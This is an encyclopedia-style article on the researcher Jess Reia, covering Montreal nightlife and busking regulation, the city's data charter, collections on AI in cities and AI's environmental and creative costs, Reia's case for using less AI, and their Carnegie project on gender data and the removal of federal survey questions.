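Rules about street music often also regulate the night. In Montreal, buskers can play above ground from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., and their amplifiers must not be audible more than 25 metres away. Percussion is forbidden. Reia treats such limits as part of *night-time governance*, the offices, councils and rules through which a city manages what happens after dark. Reia draws on Straw's idea that the night is a kind of territory, with its own population and customs.

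Montreal has long regulated what people do at night. A 1905 by-law allowed the city to punish people who wandered after dark without a good reason. During Prohibition in the United States, Americans came to Montreal to drink, and the city became famous for its nightlife. Jean Drapeau, who first became mayor in 1954, then campaigned to clean up the city's main entertainment area, the Faubourg Saint-Laurent. Anouk Bélanger, who has studied the district, argues that it gave Montreal much of its image as a festive and tolerant city. From the early 2000s, the city and local property owners redeveloped part of the district as the Quartier des Spectacles, which now hosts large festivals.

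Small venues have gained much less from this image. In Mile End, a neighbourhood known for independent music, they have struggled with rising rents and noise fines. Reia and Straw described in 2021 how the pandemic made things worse. Noise was also a concern in the reports the city commissioned for its nightlife policy, including one by Bélanger and colleagues in 2020 and one by Reia and a co-author in 2021. Reia was therefore advising the city on nightlife as well as studying it, and their seat on MTL 24/24's Night Council gave them a further stake in the subject.

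Night workers have much the same problem with data as buskers. Reia groups night-shift workers and the owners of do-it-yourself venues with street vendors and other people who struggle to be visible to their city. Visibility might bring them money or better working conditions, but an unlicensed venue that appears in a city's records is also easier for an inspector to find.

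## Artificial intelligence, gender data and public policy

Reia's work on artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of their interest in how cities make decisions. In 2020, while still in Montreal, they began working with Ana Brandusescu, a McGill researcher who has studied how governments fund and buy AI. Both wanted residents and civil society groups to have a real say in how cities adopt systems that use people's data.

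### Montreal's data charter

Montreal drafted a Digital Data Charter, a list of 13 principles for handling data, and asked the public to comment. In *A Starting Point*, Reia and Brandusescu (2021) called the draft a good first step towards better data governance. They wanted Montreal, which had a reputation as a centre of the AI industry, to protect fundamental rights and build solid rules while still encouraging innovation. They recommended changes to the principles and to the consultation.

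The charter the city adopted has 13 principles, like the draft, so the city probably kept the draft's structure even if it changed some of the wording. The principles fall under three themes, one of which is human rights, which includes privacy, inclusion and cybersecurity, according to the City of Montréal's *Montréal's digital data charter*. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Montréal's principles for protecting human rights in the digital age* lists projects where the city has applied the charter, including its open data programme, public wifi, a 5G pilot and tests of automated shuttles.

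The charter sets criteria for the city's own departments and boroughs. The city only invites other organisations to follow it, although some of them also handle a lot of data about residents. Future of Good's *The City of Montreal is establishing data partnerships with community organizations* reports that Montreal used a smart-cities grant to start 13 community projects, most of which depend on data and digital platforms. Several organisations are building a hub for data on how people travel around the city.

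For these partners, Open North's *Montréal in Common* turns the charter's principles into concrete actions and adds a tool for organisations to assess their own progress. This makes the charter easier to apply, but organisations that grade themselves have a reason to be lenient.

### AI in cities

Brandusescu and Reia then widened the discussion to other cities. They held an online symposium in February 2022 and published a collection of essays from it that July. Forty experts on five continents contributed to the book, according to the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *AI in the City*.

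In *Artificial Intelligence in the City*, Brandusescu and Reia (2022) criticize the usual argument for AI in government, that it makes services more efficient. They think people often accept this without question and assume that an efficient system will serve the public. They also point to police forces that have tried facial recognition software through free trials, which can put a system into use before anyone has to approve a purchase.

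Brandusescu and Reia recommend more public participation in decisions about AI, and they do not think the usual methods are enough. Governments mostly hold consultations, answer freedom of information requests or collect opinions people have posted elsewhere. The two also want researchers and campaigners to connect their work on digital rights with the right to the city and climate justice.

Abigail Adu-Daako and Renée Sieber suggest that people have more influence if a city involves them while it is still designing a project. Their influence also depends on the subject, and a chance to contest predictive policing probably gives residents more power than a vote on part of the budget. Adu-Daako and Sieber admit that the research they reviewed has few practical recommendations for improving public participation.

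Silvana Fumega, who directs research at the open data organisation ILDA, asks who is missing from the data. Governments use data to decide which problems to discuss, so they can easily overlook the problems of people they have not counted. Reia later took up a similar question about gender.

The editors concentrated on civil society and academia because these groups often have no part in government decisions about technology. The drawback is that readers hear less from the officials who buy AI systems and have to make them work. The book also addresses cities in general, so its influence on any one city is hard to trace.

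### Data centres and creative work

In October 2024 Reia organised a two-day workshop at UVA with MC Forelle and Yingchong Wang. Forelle is an assistant professor of engineering and society whose research includes the repair of cars that run on software. Wang is a postdoctoral researcher at the School of Data Science who studies the use of AI in museums and other cultural organisations. A collection of 40 short essays by 47 contributors followed in May 2025. Many contributors are from UVA, including several students, and others include a grantmaker at the Mozilla Foundation and an official who works on Philadelphia's nightlife. Will Straw, who co-supervised Reia's doctorate, wrote about AI and urban life.

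Reia, Forelle and Wang (2025), in *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity*, begin with AI's physical impact. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water and produce electronic waste. The hardware also needs minerals, such as lithium from Chile, Argentina and Bolivia and cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo. This is the main reason the editors want to look across countries, since people who live near a mine may suffer some of the harm from an AI system they never use, and a study of only the country where the system runs would leave them out. The UVA Environmental Institute's list of Reia's publications also includes a piece on why AI's effects on society, law and the environment need a transnational view.

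The contributors disagree about how serious the environmental problem is. Jonathan Colmer, a UVA economist, writes that almost everything people produce does some harm to the environment. He puts data centres' share of the world's electricity use at 1 to 1.5 per cent, and says it stayed fairly stable while the number of internet users doubled and traffic grew 25-fold. Better chips and cooling offset most of that growth. But he notes that investment in new data centres has surged in the last two years, so the share may not stay stable. He would like the prices of energy and water to reflect their full social cost, which would give companies a reason to use less.

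Damien Williams of UNC Charlotte is more concerned with where the damage happens. Companies often build data centres in places already short of resources, so the harm falls on the people least able to bear it. He also cites an estimate that a chatbot uses a pint of water to write one email, but acknowledges that such figures are uncertain because companies do not publish their actual consumption.

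Colmer and Williams could both be right, since a small share of the world's electricity or water can still be a serious burden on one dry county. Williams's question is more useful to a local government deciding whether to allow a data centre, but answering it requires local figures. Students Siobhán Loughney and Rachel Leach conclude that the technology's benefits do not outweigh its harms, partly because its answers are unreliable. AI models have improved greatly since they wrote, so that part of their argument is more out of date than the part about energy.

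The editors say that generative AI lets more people make images, music and text. But they also say that developers have trained many of these systems on human work without permission or credit, and that their output could make culture more uniform. They want new policies that protect creators and still allow innovation.

Wang suggests that governments could borrow from cultural policy, where approaches to the arts range from mostly market-led to publicly planned and funded. Raheem Manning, the Philadelphia official, thinks AI could help independent artists and nightlife businesses get resources that larger institutions have long dominated. He also wants safeguards to prevent AI from displacing the artists it is meant to help.

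### Reia's case for using less AI

Reia sets out their views on AI most clearly in their own essay in the collection. They argue that Western societies tend to see progress as replacing old technology with new, which makes it hard to see using less technology as an improvement. They draw on the Inuit activist Sheila Watt-Cloutier and the Brazilian Indigenous writer Ailton Krenak, who see people and land as inseparable. Reia asks whether "we need AI in a burning planet". They accept that automation is sometimes the right answer, but want people to check first whether it is the best one.

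They make five proposals for a global agenda:

- Governments and others should strictly assess whether they need AI before they adopt it.
- AI infrastructure should run on renewable energy, and AI should no longer provide services to oil and gas companies.
- Risk and impact assessments should measure the destruction AI causes, and people should use AI only when the benefits are greater.
- Global rules should respect sovereignty over minerals, technology and Indigenous land, so that less powerful countries can protect their territory and make their own decisions.
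- Non-Western communities and people who defend their land should help set the agenda.

The third proposal makes Reia's position less radical than the essay's title, "AI Minimization as Technological Progress", might suggest. Colmer also asks whether the benefits of AI outweigh its costs, but would correct the prices and let people decide how much AI to use. Reia would make using less AI the default and require adopters to justify each exception. Reia does not explain how to compare, say, faster medical diagnosis with the loss of water from a river, or who should make the comparison, so the test could produce almost any answer.

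One project in the same collection might well pass it. Mehan Jayasuriya of the Mozilla Foundation describes a plan to build a nuclear reactor near a marine wildlife reserve in Kenya. An environmental group there worked with the researcher Benson Mbani, whose team used AI to count the species in hours of video that divers had filmed. The regulator later acknowledged the site's environmental importance and the need for a formal impact study. The group had also been campaigning against the reactor, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed, but it gave local people evidence they would have struggled to collect by hand.

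The proposals on sovereignty and minimisation could also conflict. Maria Lungu points out that Africa supplies much of the labour and resources for AI but has little say in its global governance. If African governments had more say, they might choose to build more data centres. Reia would then have to decide whether sovereignty includes the right to do so.

This essay mainly concerns harm that has already happened. Reia remarks that AI is not "an idealized force that will take over Earth" but does not otherwise discuss catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Some of their examples come from politics, including the Brazilian consultants who wrote cities' technology plans. Outside academia, Reia has author pages at Live Science and Civil Beat, a news site in Hawaii, and their writing or interviews have appeared in *Estadão*, *Le Devoir* and the BBC.

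### The Carnegie project on gender

Reia now studies data about gender. In 2025 they won an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, one of 26 awarded from more than 300 nominations. Each fellow receives $200,000 for up to two years of research into why American society has become so polarised and what could bring it together, according to the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Jess Reia Selected as a 2025 Andrew Carnegie Fellow*.

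Reia's project seeks responses to "Fight Anti-Trans Polarization in the U.S.", as its title puts it. Half of it is about how the media, legislation and policy shape and reflect attitudes to gender identity, and the other half is about how gender minorities tell their own stories, preserve their memories and contribute to data that makes them visible. In both, Reia plans to examine the role of digital technologies, especially those that rely on big data and AI models, in the growing polarisation.

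That role will be difficult to isolate. An AI system that recommends posts may spread hostile material about transgender people, but it may also be responding to interest that a new law or a television report has already created. The first half of the project could help because it covers laws and media coverage as well as technology. The project's title makes clear that Reia also wants to reduce hostility towards transgender people.

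The fellowship programme usually expects fellows to produce a book or major study by the end, and Reia's award runs until 2027. Their biography at the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab still lists *Urban Music Governance* as their latest book. Their biographies list no publications from the fellowship at the Center for Democracy & Technology or the post at Data & Society.

### Being counted and being exposed

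The subject became more urgent while Reia was preparing the project. About 360 federal data collections lost at least one question on sexual orientation or gender identity between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026).

One of these collections was the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers crimes whether or not victims reported them to the police. The Williams Institute's *Erasure of Anti-Trans Violence Data in the United States* (2026) explains that, without the gender identity questions, researchers can no longer identify transgender people in the sample. They therefore cannot use it to track whether violence against transgender people is rising or falling. The Movement Advancement Project, an advocacy think tank, says gender identity data also helps governments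 find disparities and decide where to send money and services.

Supporters of removing the questions have a different view of what the government should record. President Trump declared in Executive Order 14168, signed on 20 January 2025, that there are two sexes, male and female, and that a person's sex cannot change. The order describes gender identity as a subjective sense of self that is not a meaningful basis for identification and cannot replace sex. Trump argued that using it in place of sex harms women, for example by letting men into women's shelters. He told agencies that forms asking for a person's sex must offer only male or female and must not ask about gender identity.

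This is a stronger argument against replacing sex with gender identity than against recording both. A researcher who accepts the order's definition of sex could still want to know how often people who identify as transgender are victims of crime. Supporters can reply that asking about gender identity gives official recognition to an idea they reject. That reasoning does not extend to sexual orientation, but at least 60 collections dropped questions about that too. The Williams Institute notes that the order did not explicitly require this.

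Transgender people also have reason to be wary of these questions. An agency that knows who they are could share the information, lose it or use it against them after a change of government. People who fear this may refuse to answer or answer falsely, which also makes the figures less reliable.

The Carnegie project treats data as a way for gender minorities to become visible, and Reia's UVA Batten School biography mentions an interest in citizen-generated data and in how AI is changing ideas of evidence and representation. But in their book on buskers, Reia warned that visibility can be unsafe and that counting informal workers can lead to more surveillance. Together, these suggest that Reia wants people to be counted when they have some control over the process and can decline to take part. This is an inference from their other work, because the descriptions of the Carnegie project do not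 specify which federal questions, if any, Reia would restore.

Data that communities collect themselves could fill only part of the gap. A national survey can use a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, whereas a community project mostly reaches people who already know and trust it. Community data is not necessarily safer either. Survey agencies usually publish totals without names, but a community archive may contain photographs, voice recordings and life stories that would let anyone who obtained them recognise the contributors.
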